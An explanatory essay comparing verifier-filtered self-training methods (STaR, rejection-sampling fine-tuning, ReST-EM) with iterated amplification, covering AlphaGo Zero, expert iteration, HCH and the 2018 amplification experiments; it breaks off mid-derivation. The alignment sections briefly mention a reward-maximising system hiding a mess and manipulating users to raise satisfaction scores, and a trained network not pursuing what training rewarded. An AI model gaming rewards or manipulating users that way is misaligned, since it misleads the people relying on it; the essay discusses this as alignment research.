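# Why verifier-filtered self-training is not the same as iterated amplification

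## The training loop that both methods share

Verifier-filtered self-training and iterated amplification both improve an AI model by training it on better answers than it would normally give. In verifier-filtered self-training, the model writes many answers to a problem, and a verifier accepts or rejects each one. The verifier can be any procedure outside the model, such as an answer key, a suite of software tests or a program that checks proofs. Developers then train the model on the accepted answers. In iterated amplification (IDA), proposed by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, a person called the overseer splits a hard question into parts, gives the parts to copies of the model and combines their replies. The model then learns to produce the combined answer directly. IDA uses no verifier. Christiano meant it as a way to train AI systems that do what people want, even on tasks too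 hard for a person to check.

Both methods spend extra effort to get a better answer out of the current model, train the model to give that answer without the extra effort, and then repeat the cycle. Loops with a verifier now work very well in mathematics and programming, but their success doesn't by itself show that IDA would work too.

### How a model learns from text, including its own

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers (weights) that turns a piece of text into a probability for every possible next fragment. A program samples an answer by drawing one fragment at random according to these probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. Because sampling is random, a model that solves a certain problem one time in ten will usually produce a few correct solutions in fifty attempts, and the difficulty is picking them out from the wrong ones.

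Training changes a model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science of general-purpose AI, describes two main stages. In pre-training, developers expose the model to billions or trillions of examples of text and other data, and it learns general patterns from them. Fine-tuning then uses more specific material. In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply example answers and adjust the weights to make the model more likely to write them. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, so developers don't need to supply examples. Each answer receives a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. When the reward comes from a verifier, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which developers use for tasks such as mathematics and code.

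Current models often write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought or a rationale. A model counting the days from 3 March to 20 April might write that 28 days remain in March, that April adds 20, and that the total is 48. The rationale is everything before the final number, and an answer key contains only that number.

Distillation usually means training a "student" model on the outputs of a more powerful "teacher". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that distillation cannot directly advance the state of the art, since the teacher must already exist. The training loop that both methods share avoids this limit by building the teacher from the student.

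### The cycle

In symbols, the loop is

M(n+1) = Distill(Improve(M(n)))

M(n) is the model after n rounds. Improve(M(n)) is a larger, slower system that calls M(n) many times or runs it for longer, and so produces better outputs than one quick call would. Distill trains a fast model, M(n+1), to reproduce those outputs, and the next round builds a new slow system around it. For the model to improve each round, the slow system has to be better than the fast model inside it, and training has to preserve enough of that advantage.

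The formula leaves the word "better" undefined. *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) gives a definition from reinforcement-learning theory. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, and its value V^π(s) is the expected reward from following it from situation s onwards. A policy improvement operator takes π and returns a new policy π′ such that V^π′(s) ≥ V^π(s) in every situation s. So "better" means more expected reward, and the definition is meaningless without a reward. The guarantee also assumes exact knowledge of how much reward each action leads to. A real search uses estimates, and the paper warns that improvement by those estimates does not guarantee actual improvement. Unless something corrects the estimates, a loop could therefore run for many rounds, appearing to improve in each one, without making any real progress.

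### AlphaGo Zero

The best-known example of the loop is AlphaGo Zero, a program DeepMind presented in October 2017 that learned the board game Go without any records of human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) describes a single neural network that takes a board position and produces two outputs. The first, p, gives a probability for each possible move and serves as a quick guess at what to play. The second, v, estimates who will win. Training starts from random weights, so neither output is useful at first.

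The program chooses each move with a Monte Carlo tree search rather than directly from p. The search explores possible continuations of the game in 1,600 simulations, which take about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation starts at the current position and works down the tree of continuations, always picking the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average evaluation of the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move. U is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the probability that the network gave the move and N is the number of simulations that have already tried it. When a simulation reaches a position outside the tree, the network evaluates the position, and the search updates Q for every move along the path. As simulations accumulate, the choice of moves depends less on P and more on Q, so a move that the network rated as probable gets a smaller share of the simulations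 if the search finds a strong reply to it.

The search then turns its visit counts into a new set of move probabilities, π. With the setting for the first thirty moves of a game, a move that attracted 1,200 of the 1,600 simulations gets a probability of 75%. These probabilities usually pick much stronger moves than p does, which is why Silver and colleagues call the search a "policy improvement operator". The program plays both sides of a game this way, records the winner as z (+1 or −1 from the point of view of the player to move), and adjusts the weights θ to reduce

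l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The first term pulls the estimate v towards the actual winner. The second, a sum over all moves a, pulls the quick guess p towards the search's choice. The third only keeps the weights small. In the notation of the cycle, the search is Improve and this training step is Distill.

After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A version with a larger network, trained for 40 days, reached a rating of 5,185 on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. The network alone, playing its top guess without search, rated 3,055. That made it nearly as strong as the complete 2015 AlphaGo, which rated 3,144 and used search and 176 graphics processors to beat the European champion.

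The reflex never caught up with the search, though. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an essay on AI policy, describes the end of the 40-day run as a plateau at which the network could no longer meaningfully improve its predictions of the searching player. A gap of 2,130 points remained. (The rating test allowed five seconds of search per move, far more than in training, so the gap somewhat overstates what distillation lost.)

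Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, DeepMind's announcement of the result, wrote that the program learns "from the strongest player in the world: AlphaGo itself". The moves do come from AlphaGo itself, but the standard for a good move comes partly from the rules of Go, which determine who has won. The rules score any finished game that the search reaches. They also supply z, which trains v, which in turn guides every later search. Finally, they determine the winners when two networks are compared. In the main training procedure, a new network took over generating games only if it won more than 55% of 400 games against the current best. The loop therefore depends in several places on an external objective, a standard of success that neither the network nor the search can alter, although AlphaGo Zero does not filter its outputs as the language-model methods do, because it did not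 discard lost games.

### Expert iteration

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, found the same cycle independently and named it expert iteration. Their first version appeared before the AlphaGo Zero paper was published, but after DeepMind had submitted it. They took the idea from a psychological theory that separates fast, intuitive thinking from slow, deliberate reasoning. Studying a game deeply improves a person's intuitions, which make further study more productive. In their algorithm, a tree search is the slow "expert" and a neural network is the fast "apprentice". The apprentice generates positions by playing against itself, and the expert searches each one. A new apprentice trains on the expert's choices and then guides the search, which makes the expert stronger.

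They tested it on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges of the board, using a 9-by-9 grid and 10,000 simulations per move. With a trained apprentice guiding it, the search won 97% of its games against the plain search, though it ran at half the speed. Doubling the plain search's simulations gave it a win rate of only 56% against the original. Apprentices from late in training also comfortably beat earlier experts, so the fast network had become stronger than the slow search used to train its predecessors. The final program won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former Olympiad champion program, with equal numbers of simulations, and 59.3% when MoHex had ten times as many.

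The training target also mattered. An apprentice trained on the expert's full distribution of visits was about 50 Elo points stronger than one trained only on the chosen move, although the two predicted that move about equally well. The distribution records which decisions were close, so the apprentice can make its mistakes where they do little harm.

*Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues, 2026) gives a general form of the training step in expert iteration. The next apprentice minimises its mismatch with the expert's move preferences, plus λ times its mismatch with an estimate of each position's value. Setting λ to zero leaves pure imitation. Anthony and colleagues began with that version, and it worked. Its training formula contains no reward and only trains a fast model to copy a slow one. The reward came in through the expert,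 whose search played simulated games to the end and counted the wins. Two loops can therefore have the same training formula even if only one of them has a definition of success that comes from outside the loop.

Extending the cycle from board games to language was an open problem for some time. In early 2025 Forethought considered it "not at all clear" that a language model could improve in the same way, since progress might level off quickly or each step might take too long. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) applied a loop closely related to AlphaGo Zero's to language. Their model writes explanations of the positions that would follow its most promising moves, then combines them into one explanation of the current position, including why the alternatives are worse. It then trains on the combined explanation. Over seven rounds its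 rating rose from 1782 to 2697, near the median grandmaster's 2730 in online blitz chess.

The climb is impressive, but it gives little evidence of what a language model could do unaided. The model reads its positions through a separate chess network that already plays at a near-superhuman level, so some of the gain may come from learning to put that network's existing strength into words. Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than any human, also checks the candidate moves for mistakes. Prose has replaced visit counts, but the game of chess still determines what counts as success.

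### Why alignment researchers took an interest

Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. Reinforcement learning makes this problem severe, because a system that maximises a reward will exploit any difference between the reward and what people wanted. For example, a system rewarded for making a room look clean is also rewarded for hiding the mess. On 19 October 2017, one day after DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, Christiano published *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, a short post that presented the program as a proof of concept for a way around this problem.

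In Christiano's account, as in the cycle above, the network learns to skip the compute-heavy search, the search gets stronger as the network improves, and the network "chases this moving target". Christiano was interested in the fact that this loop can be described without starting from a reward. AlphaGo Zero takes a procedure for improving a policy and moves towards a fixed point, which is a policy that the procedure no longer changes. If someone found a procedure that made a model more capable without changing its aims, running the loop with it could turn a weak model with good aims into a powerful one with the same aims, and nobody would have to write those aims down as a formula.

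Christiano said that using tree search to achieve a simple goal in the real world would not preserve alignment. Go avoids this problem because winning is all that anyone wants from a Go program. Outside games, a stronger search for a badly chosen goal is just better at reaching the wrong outcome. Christiano suggested letting the model "think longer" instead, for instance by having a question-answering system break a question into pieces and answer each one separately. If the first model is close enough to being aligned, more thinking might make it both smarter and more aligned. Christiano's post presents this as a hope and a research programme. AlphaGo Zero's results are not direct evidence either way, because Go doesn't test whether a procedure preserves anyone's aims.

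Christiano's post equates AlphaGo Zero's amplification step with tree search, then adds in a parenthesis that, more precisely, the step also includes playing on "to see who wins". If a person who thinks longer replaces the search, the loop has the same structure, but there is no longer a game result at the end.

Christiano and others later made this difference part of the definition of the method. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes iterated amplification as closely related to expert iteration, "except that it uses no external reward function". OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), which announced that work, explains the contrast in terms of the training signal, the means of evaluating how well a system is doing so that it can learn. Expert iteration reinforces a signal that already exists,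 such as the score in Go, whereas iterated amplification has to build one from scratch.

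## How iterated amplification builds its training signal

Christiano and colleagues begin by sorting tasks by where their training signal can come from. Some tasks have an "algorithmic" signal, because a program can score the result (as in Go) or generate correct examples. Others have a "human" signal. For example, no program can judge whether someone is driving well, but a person can demonstrate good driving or judge it. The remaining tasks are "beyond human scale", because one person can't do them or take in enough of the situation to judge another's attempt. Examples include designing a city's transit system and managing the security of a large computer network.

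Developers who want to train a model on such a task have two obvious but poor fallbacks. They can wait for long-run results, but in transit planning each data point takes ten years to arrive. Or they can train on a proxy, something easy to measure that usually goes along with what they want. Christiano and colleagues' example is user-reported satisfaction, which a system could raise by manipulating users.

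Iterated amplification tries to build a training signal for a large task from human judgments on small ones. According to OpenAI's announcement, this assumes that a person who can't do the whole task can still split any piece of it into clear, smaller components, and that the person can do very small instances of the task. For example, defending a whole network is too much for anyone to oversee, but an engineer can divide the job into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how these might interact. The engineer can also judge whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

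In *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019) compare IDA to a recursive algorithm in which answers to the easiest problems are the base case and the human's way of reducing a problem to slightly easier ones is the recursive step. They describe IDA as similar to AlphaZero, except that a learned model of human reasoning steps replaces the game simulator.

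### Amplifying a single answer

Christiano's *Capability amplification* (2019) gives an example in which a weak question-answering system can't answer whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water. A person with twenty seconds and access to the system asks it how solubility is measured, how much salt dissolves in a litre of water (360 grams), and how much sugar dissolves in the same amount (2 kilograms). The person then answers that sugar is about six times more soluble. The system could supply both quantities but couldn't compare them, so the person did.

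Christiano and colleagues write Amplify^H(X) for this kind of composite, where H is the overseer and X is the model. H receives a question Q and writes a subquestion Q₁. X returns an answer A₁. H reads it, writes Q₂, and continues for a fixed number of rounds before writing a final answer A. A separate copy of X answers each subquestion without seeing the others. X then learns to produce A from Q alone through ordinary supervised learning. In the cycle described earlier, Amplify^H is the Improve step and the supervised learning is the Distill step.

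X starts out answering at random, so its first sub-answers are useless and H is in effect working alone. H can still answer some easy questions, and X learns to copy those answers. H can then rely on X for the simple parts of slightly harder questions, and X learns to answer those harder questions too. H's job gradually shifts from answering to coordinating.

The improvement in each round can be small. Christiano and colleagues argue that if ten copies working together do 10% better than one copy alone, X still has something to learn from. They also think that coordinating copies of a model should be easier than running a human organisation. The copies can work one after another on a problem that doesn't split into parallel parts. And since training prepares each copy only to answer the question in front of it, H has no office politics to manage. This last point depends on training producing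 what the developers intended.

### Four processes running at once

A neural network may need millions of examples, far more than a person could produce by working through subquestions. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a second model, H′, which learns to imitate the overseer. Their system runs four processes in parallel:

1. H answers a sample of questions with X's help, and the system stores a transcript of each, τ = (Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Q_k, A_k, A).
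2. H′ trains on the transcripts, learning to predict which subquestion H asks next and which final answer H gives.
3. H′ takes H's place and answers many more questions with X's help. Each one yields a pair (Q, A).
4. X trains on these pairs.

Most of X's training targets therefore come from Amplify^H′(X), in which no person takes part. This saves labour because H′ has less to learn than X does. H′ only has to learn individual steps, splitting a question or combining some answers, while X answers the sub-questions. As X improves, it returns kinds of sub-answers that are missing from H′'s earlier training transcripts, so H must keep providing new ones throughout training.

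One of the tasks in the 2018 experiments shows the whole process at a small scale. A permutation σ is a rule that sends each of 64 elements to another element, with no two going to the same place. The question is where an element x ends up after m applications of the rule, written σ^m(x). The overseer's method is to do half the steps, then the other half, and add a single step if m is odd:

σ^(2j)(x) = σ^j(σ^j(x))

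σ^(2j+1)(x) = σ(σ^j(σ^j(x)))

Suppose that Q asks where element 5 goes after 13 steps. H asks X where 5 goes after 6 steps, and X answers 40. H asks where 40 goes after 6 steps, and X answers 22. H then looks up where a single step takes 22, finds 9, and answers 9. The pair "element 5, 13 steps: 9" joins X's training data, and nothing in the process compares the 9 with the true answer. (If X's first reply was wrong and everything after it was right, the 9 is certainly wrong, because a permutation never sends two elements to the same place.)

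Questions with m equal to 2 or 3 need only single-step lookups, so X's targets for them soon become reliable. Once X has learned those, H can handle 4 to 7 steps, then 8 to 15, and so on up to 63. Computing σ^63(x) entirely from single steps would take 63 lookups, but with a trained X it takes two calls to X and one lookup. The system never builds the full tree of subquestions, because each training target breaks a question down by only one level and relies on what X has already learned to answer the subquestions.

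Training then discards the decomposition. X learns to map questions to answers and may use a very different method from the overseer's. Christiano and colleagues count this as an advantage, because solving the parts of a problem separately is often much less efficient than treating the problem as a whole. But it also makes distillation harder, and Evans and colleagues use long multiplication to show how distillation can fail. A person can teach a model to split 384 × 19 into 300 × 19 and 84 × 19, and to keep splitting until only single digits and tens remain. But a small neural network can't learn to multiply large integers in a single pass even from correct answers, so it won't learn to from its own answers. They point out that, in general, no model can compress an exponentially large tree of calls into one call. AlphaGo Zero's network couldn't fully compress its search either, but it was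 still very strong.

### How the overseer's choices define the task

Nothing so far specifies what makes an answer good. Christiano and colleagues write that the objective is "implicit in the way that the human coordinates the copies". Another of their toy tasks, finding the shortest path between two points in a network of one-way links, makes this fairly concrete.

To find the distance from s to t, the overseer chooses the first point on the path, asks X for the distance from there to t, and adds one. To choose that first point, the overseer collects two candidates, one from X and the other either a second attempt by X or a random neighbour of s. The overseer discards any candidate that s doesn't link to. If both remain, the overseer asks X how far each one is from t and keeps the closer.

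X never receives a reward for short paths or an example of a shortest path longer than one link. It learns to find short paths because the overseer keeps the closer candidate. If the overseer kept the farther one, X would learn a different task with the same training code.

Christiano and colleagues apply the same idea to choosing between two designs for a public transit system. The overseer might begin by asking how useful each design is, what it would cost and what risks it carries. Each of these subquestions splits further. Usefulness depends on which routes and groups of riders a design serves well, on its capacity and on how often the service breaks down. Cost includes construction, maintenance, disruption during building and the effect on the landscape. Another subquestion is how to weigh money spent now against money spent decades later, which depends on interest rates and on how much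 people care about the future.

Many of the questions at the bottom are factual, and copies of X could research them, but the answers don't settle which design is better. Suppose the copies report that the first design would carry more passengers in total, while the second would reach districts that have no service today. Two overseers could accept both findings and still choose different designs. The overseer's choice becomes the training target for X, so X learns the overseer's view of fairness along with the facts about capacity. The overseer's values also affect the earlier choice of subquestions. An overseer who never asks about disruption during construction trains X to ignore it.

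Christiano and colleagues hope that X will learn such value judgments while it learns to make sophisticated decisions. They also say that their method would be unnecessary if there were an external measure of quality, because an AI could then search for whatever predictor worked best without a person proposing a decomposition. Verifier-filtered self-training applies to exactly the cases where such a measure exists. In IDA, the decomposition both defines the task and helps solve it, so a badly chosen decomposition trains the model to do the wrong task well, and nothing in the training process would reveal the mistake.

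### HCH, the idealised limit

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, gives a compact definition of the version of IDA described here. Amp(M) is the procedure in which a human H answers a question with access to a model M. Imitative amplification means repeatedly training M to imitate Amp(M). Perfect training would come to rest only at a fixed point, where M already gives the same answers as the amplified system:

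M = Amp(M)

Such a model answers questions as H would if H could consult that same model. Christiano calls it HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". One can picture it as an endless tree of people, each of whom answers one question and passes subquestions to the people below.

*Capability amplification* builds nearly the same object from the bottom up, starting with an empty policy, ∅, which never answers anything. One round of amplification gives ∅⁺, which is just the person and their tools. A second round gives ∅⁺⁺, which is the person consulting copies of ∅⁺, so it consists of people consulting people. However many rounds follow, the result is a computation made only out of H, although the work it requires grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

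The hope is that IDA could preserve human aims because, in the ideal case, only people contribute to the answer. But this argument covers only amplification. A real system also trains a neural network to imitate each result, and the network may not pursue what its training rewarded. Hubinger treats this as a separate problem, inner alignment, which needs its own safeguards.

No training run could reach HCH, which according to Hubinger would take unlimited data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time. HCH is useful for describing the goal of imitative amplification, so that people can ask whether the goal is good. Hubinger says the answer depends heavily on which humans are in the tree and what policy they follow.

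It is also unclear how capable such a tree would be. Christiano imagines asking it for a very good textbook on general relativity when each person works for only one day and has never encountered calculus. It may be impossible to teach anyone the theory in a day. In that case, the understanding would have to be spread across many people, who must still write individual sentences that explain the theory correctly. Christiano calls this a hard problem and offers no solution.

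### The 2018 experiment

The experiments addressed a narrower worry about whether the loop would work at all. X learns from targets built from its own answers, those targets keep changing, and there is no game result to correct them. In a comment under *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" than iterated amplification in general and more likely to be stable, and said this was part of the motivation for the experiments.

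Christiano and colleagues chose five algorithmic tasks and trained a fresh model, X, on each. X was a small Transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, but it read lists of symbols rather than prose. For each problem, X received a set of facts, such as all the links in a network, and answered questions about them. The overseer could only look up these facts one at a time.

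| Task | Question for X | How the overseer splits it | Calls to the overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of this variable? | Look up its definition, then evaluate the two variables in it | 6,000 |
| Permutation powering | Where does x go after m steps? | Take half the steps, twice | 7,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do the function's values add up to over all inputs that match this pattern? | Put 0, then 1, in the first blank and add the results | 10,000 |
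| Union find | Which label belongs to the group containing x? | Find a point on the way to the labelled one and ask about that | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from s to t? | Find the first step and ask for the remaining distance | 24,000 |

For comparison, OpenAI trained the same kind of model by supervised learning on correct answers. X learned all five tasks with iterated amplification, at worst modestly more slowly than the supervised model, and came close to its accuracy. OpenAI's stated goal was to match supervised learning with less information, and the experiment met it. The supervised model needed tens of millions of correct answers, about a thousand times the number of calls to the overseer. These figures count different things, since a call to the overseer returns a way of splitting a problem and not its solution, but they are the right ones to compare if a person has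 to supply either the "splits" or the answers.

Generating the targets roughly doubled the computation per question. Each target took between three and ten calls to both X and H′, and X trained on it about ten times before the system discarded it, so producing the targets took about as much computation as learning from them. To keep the targets stable as X changed, the system generated sub-answers with an average of X's weights over roughly the last thousand training batches instead of its newest weights.

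The problems grew from size 8 to size 64 during training. The system raised the difficulty whenever X correctly predicted at least 85% of the targets in its own dataset. Those targets came from Amplify^H′(X), so the curriculum advanced based on X's agreement with the amplified system. The result is more impressive because even raising the difficulty didn't require the true answers, but an X that had accurately learned wrong targets would have advanced just as quickly. The researchers could tell that this hadn't happened only because they had the correct answers for testing.

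One safeguard inside the loop was that the overseer returned a question mark, instead of guessing, when sub-answers were inconsistent or inconclusive. The 85% rule ignored those cases because a question mark is easy to predict. The safeguard catches a supposed first step that isn't a neighbour of the starting point, but it can't catch wrong answers that are consistent with each other.

Throughout training, X remained less accurate than the amplified system it was imitating. The amplified system was slightly less accurate on questions at one level than X was on questions one level shallower. These losses could build up over many levels, but they stayed small over the few levels here. *Training a tiny SupAmp model on easy tasks*, a later rerun on a tiny scale, yielded few insights but did find that X could become more reliable than its amplified overseer.

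The main limitation is that H was a hard-coded algorithm. OpenAI said that using a real person "introduces complications" and left it for later. Christiano and colleagues write that the experiments do not show whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks, or whether a model could learn the messy decompositions that people would produce. They also picked tasks with known solutions so that they could measure success easily, whereas the method is meant for tasks where nobody can do that. They chose the mix of training questions so that every subquestion that might come up had a reasonable chance of appearing. For an open-ended task, the designer would have to work out the right mix.

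The overseer's lookups matter at least as much. Christiano and colleagues call them primitive questions, such as where one step of the permutation takes 22 or whether two points are linked, and the system always answered them correctly. So although no external objective scored X's answers, every chain of reasoning ended in facts guaranteed to be correct, and an algorithm that made no mistakes supplied the examples of how to combine them. A transit planner who asks how often a line will be out of service has no source of guaranteed answers. The team also based its training settings on early supervised runs, which relied on having the correct answers. A project working on a task beyond human scale could not have done this.

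The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn a task from its own amplified answers without drifting into error, when both the decomposition and the basic facts are right. Christiano and colleagues left the harder test, on complex tasks that no other training strategy can handle, to future work. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested a loosely related arrangement with real people but did not train a model on the results. The AI model, rather than the person, split each question into subtasks, suggested answers where it was confident and left the rest to the person. Groups of three people reached 64.5% accuracy with this help and 62.5% without it, but on the questions the model alone got wrong, their accuracy was 21.8% with help and 36.2% without.

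## How self-taught reasoning and rejection sampling filter by known answers

Iterated amplification needs an overseer because its intended tasks have no answer key, but many other tasks have one. The key to a multiple-choice quiz lists only the right letters, so a model can't learn to reason by copying it. But a program can use the key to sort the model's own attempts at reasoning by whether they end in the right letter. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) built a training loop around this idea and called it the Self-Taught Reasoner (*STaR*). Later methods take more samples, or use reinforcement learning instead of a filter, but they still depend on checking the final answer.

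### The STaR loop

STaR starts with a pre-trained model M, a large set of problems with known answers, and a few problems (typically ten) for which someone has also written a rationale. In its basic form, each round has three steps:

1. The current model reads the worked examples and then a new problem, and writes a rationale followed by an answer. It does this for thousands of problems.
2. A program compares each answer with the key. It keeps the attempts that reached the right answer and discards the rest.
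3. The developers fine-tune the original model M on the attempts that remain. The fine-tuned model writes the rationales in the next round.

The rounds continue until accuracy stops improving. Step 3 always restarts training from M, because training one model repeatedly on the same problems would make it more likely to memorise them. Each round therefore passes on a better set of rationales but not its changes to the weights.

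Nobody checks the rationales themselves. Zelikman and colleagues assume that rationales leading to right answers are better than those leading to wrong ones. That is plausible on average, but faulty reasoning sometimes reaches a right answer.

### How the filter changes the training data

Let p(r, a | x) be the probability that the model, given problem x, writes rationale r and then answer a. If y is the right answer, the filter keeps an attempt only when a = y. Among the attempts it keeps, rationale r appears with probability

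q(r | x) = p(r, y | x) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ p(r, y | x), summed over all rationales r

Z(x) is the model's pass rate on the problem, the chance that a single attempt is right. Dividing the joint probability of a rationale and a right answer by Z(x) gives q, the model's own distribution of rationales conditioned on the answer being right.

Suppose a model adds up a shopping bill correctly by a sound method 15% of the time, gets the right total through two errors that cancel out 5% of the time, and gets the wrong total the other 80%. Filtering by the known total removes every wrong answer, so 75% of the remaining training examples use the sound method and 25% contain the cancelling errors. The ratio between them is still three to one because the filter treats all rationales that reach the right total the same. It also can't supply a rationale that the model never writes.

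A model that learned q perfectly would solve this problem every time after one round, and a second round would change nothing. Further rounds help because a model that has practised on some problems becomes better at others, including training problems that it failed before. (The formula for q is exact when the model samples its attempts at random. STaR takes one attempt per problem and picks the most probable fragment at nearly every point, so it only approximates q.)

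The filter has nothing to pass on when every attempt fails. If a model's pass rate on a problem is 1%, sixteen attempts have a 15% chance of including a success, and a hundred have a 63% chance. If the rate is zero, no number of attempts will help. Zelikman and colleagues found that their basic loop eventually stopped solving new training problems for this reason.

### Reasoning back from the answer

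The program uses rationalization to get training examples from problems the model got wrong. It adds the right answer to the prompt as a hint and has the model write a new rationale. In one worked example in the prompt, the question is where you put your grapes just before checking out, and "grocery cart" is marked as the correct choice. The rationale is that the answer should be a place where groceries go before checkout, and a grocery cart fits best. The model imitates this pattern on the problems it failed. The program then deletes the hint from the training data, so each example looks as if the model had found the answer unaided.

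Rationalization in effect tries to sample from q directly, without waiting for the model to happen to reach the correct answer. It matches q only roughly, because a model that is given the answer can write a rationale to fit it that the model would almost never write while looking for the answer.

### The link to reinforcement learning

STaR trains by ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and its training step never mentions a reward. Zelikman and colleagues show that it nevertheless approximates reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The total expected reward over the problem set is

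J = Σ E[1(â = y)]

Here â is the model's answer, and 1(â = y) equals 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise. J is just the sum of the pass rates. To raise it, training needs the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights increases J fastest. The derivative of a probability p equals p times the derivative of log p, so the gradient is also an average over the model's own samples:

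∇J = Σ E[1(â = y) · ∇log p(r̂, â | x)]

Methods that estimate this average from samples are called policy gradient methods. The term ∇log p(r̂, â | x) is the change that makes a particular rationale and answer more likely, and supervised fine-tuning on that example makes the same change. The factor in front of it is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so deleting the wrong attempts and fine-tuning on the right ones is the same update as rewarding the right ones. STaR's reward is implicit in its choice of training data, as expert iteration's was in its search.

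The equivalence is approximate for two reasons. STaR picks its most confident rationale instead of sampling, which makes the estimate less noisy but may bias it towards familiar kinds of reasoning. It also takes many training steps on one batch of attempts, but the formula is exact only for attempts generated with the current weights.

### What STaR achieved

For the arithmetic task, Zelikman and colleagues trained GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, to add two numbers of up to five digits. Each rationale was a column addition that recorded every carry. Before training, GPT-J added two-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time, even with examples in the prompt. One round with rationalization raised this to 32%, and after 16 rounds overall accuracy was 89.5%. A baseline trained on 10,000 problems with answers but no rationales reached 76.3%. The comparison is loose, because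 STaR drew 10,000 problems from a pool of 50,000 in every round and also had worked examples of column addition. Without rationalization, the model generally did poorly on numbers of each length until it was good at numbers one digit shorter.

The other two tests used ordinary language. CommonsenseQA has everyday multiple-choice questions with five options, and GSM8K has school maths problems that take two to eight steps.

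| Training of GPT-J | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None, worked examples in the prompt | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuning on answers alone | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without rationalization | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with rationalization | 72.5% | 10.7% |

On CommonsenseQA, STaR nearly matched the 73.0% scored by GPT-3, a model 30 times larger that was fine-tuned on the answers alone. Keeping the worked examples in the prompt during fine-tuning helped, since STaR scored 69.9% without them. Zelikman and colleagues also asked 20 crowdworkers to rank rationales for questions that the model had answered correctly both before and after training. The crowdworkers were 30% more likely to rank the later rationale higher, so filtering only by the answer letter had also improved the reasoning somewhat.

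The loop depends heavily on early success. On GSM8K, GPT-J solved so few problems that STaR without rationalization could use only a quarter of the training set, and rationalization contributed examples for just 0.5%. GPT-2, an even weaker model, couldn't get started on arithmetic. Questions with two options cause the opposite problem. Guessing succeeds half the time, which lets many poor rationales pass the filter.

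All these scores are now out of date. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, lists 92.6% on GSM8K for its larger model after pre-training alone, with eight examples in the prompt.

### More attempts at each problem

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, used a simpler method with one round and no hints. They first fine-tuned a pre-trained model on the human-written solutions in GSM8K. The fine-tuned model then wrote 100 solutions to each training problem. A program discarded any solution with a wrong final answer or a miscalculated step, and kept one solution for each distinct list of equations. The researchers then trained the original pre-trained model on the human solutions and the surviving new ones.

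This method is called rejection-sampling fine-tuning. In statistics, rejection sampling means drawing from a conditional distribution by discarding every draw that fails the condition, which is how the filter produces q. Fine-tuning this way raised the accuracy of LLaMA-7B, which has seven billion parameters, from 35.9% to 41.7%.

The number of distinct correct solutions mattered more than the total number of correct solutions. LLaMA-7B found about 53 correct solutions per problem, with only about five distinct lists of equations among them. Training on all the correct solutions worked about as well as training on only the distinct ones, but took much longer. The 33-billion-parameter version was correct about 89 times out of 100, with fewer than three distinct lists per problem. It gained nothing from training on its own solutions, because a model that already solves its training problems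 in one or two standard ways learns little from solving them again.

Pooling solutions from several models brought the number of distinct lists to about 13 per problem and raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy to 49.3%. Some of that improvement comes from distillation from larger models. But the 33-billion-parameter model also improved when it trained on solutions from the smaller models, which were weaker but produced more varied solutions.

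Yuan and colleagues succeeded with random sampling, which contradicts an earlier finding. Zelikman and colleagues had sampled at higher temperatures, which make less probable fragments of text more likely, and got worse models because more of the right answers came with wrong reasoning. Yuan and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7, one of those that had failed before. Their better models and extra check on each calculation may explain the difference.

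### ReST-EM and expectation-maximisation

In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) combined random sampling with repeated rounds in a method called ReST-EM, which they tested on Google's PaLM 2 models. In each round, the model writes 32 solutions to each of 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset, or 64 programs for each of 2,342 coding problems from the APPS dataset. The method keeps solutions that match an answer key or programs that pass a set of tests, then trains the original model on at most ten per problem.

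The name refers to expectation-maximisation (EM), a statistical method for fitting a model when part of the data is hidden. Let s be a whole solution, and let O = 1 mean that the solution is right. The aim is to raise log p(O = 1 | x), the logarithm of the pass rate. Computing it directly would mean adding up every solution the model could possibly write. But for any distribution q over solutions,

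log p(O = 1 | x) ≥ E_q[log p(O = 1 | x, s)] − KL(q ‖ p)

KL(q ‖ p) measures how far q is from the model's own distribution p. EM raises the right-hand side in two alternating steps:

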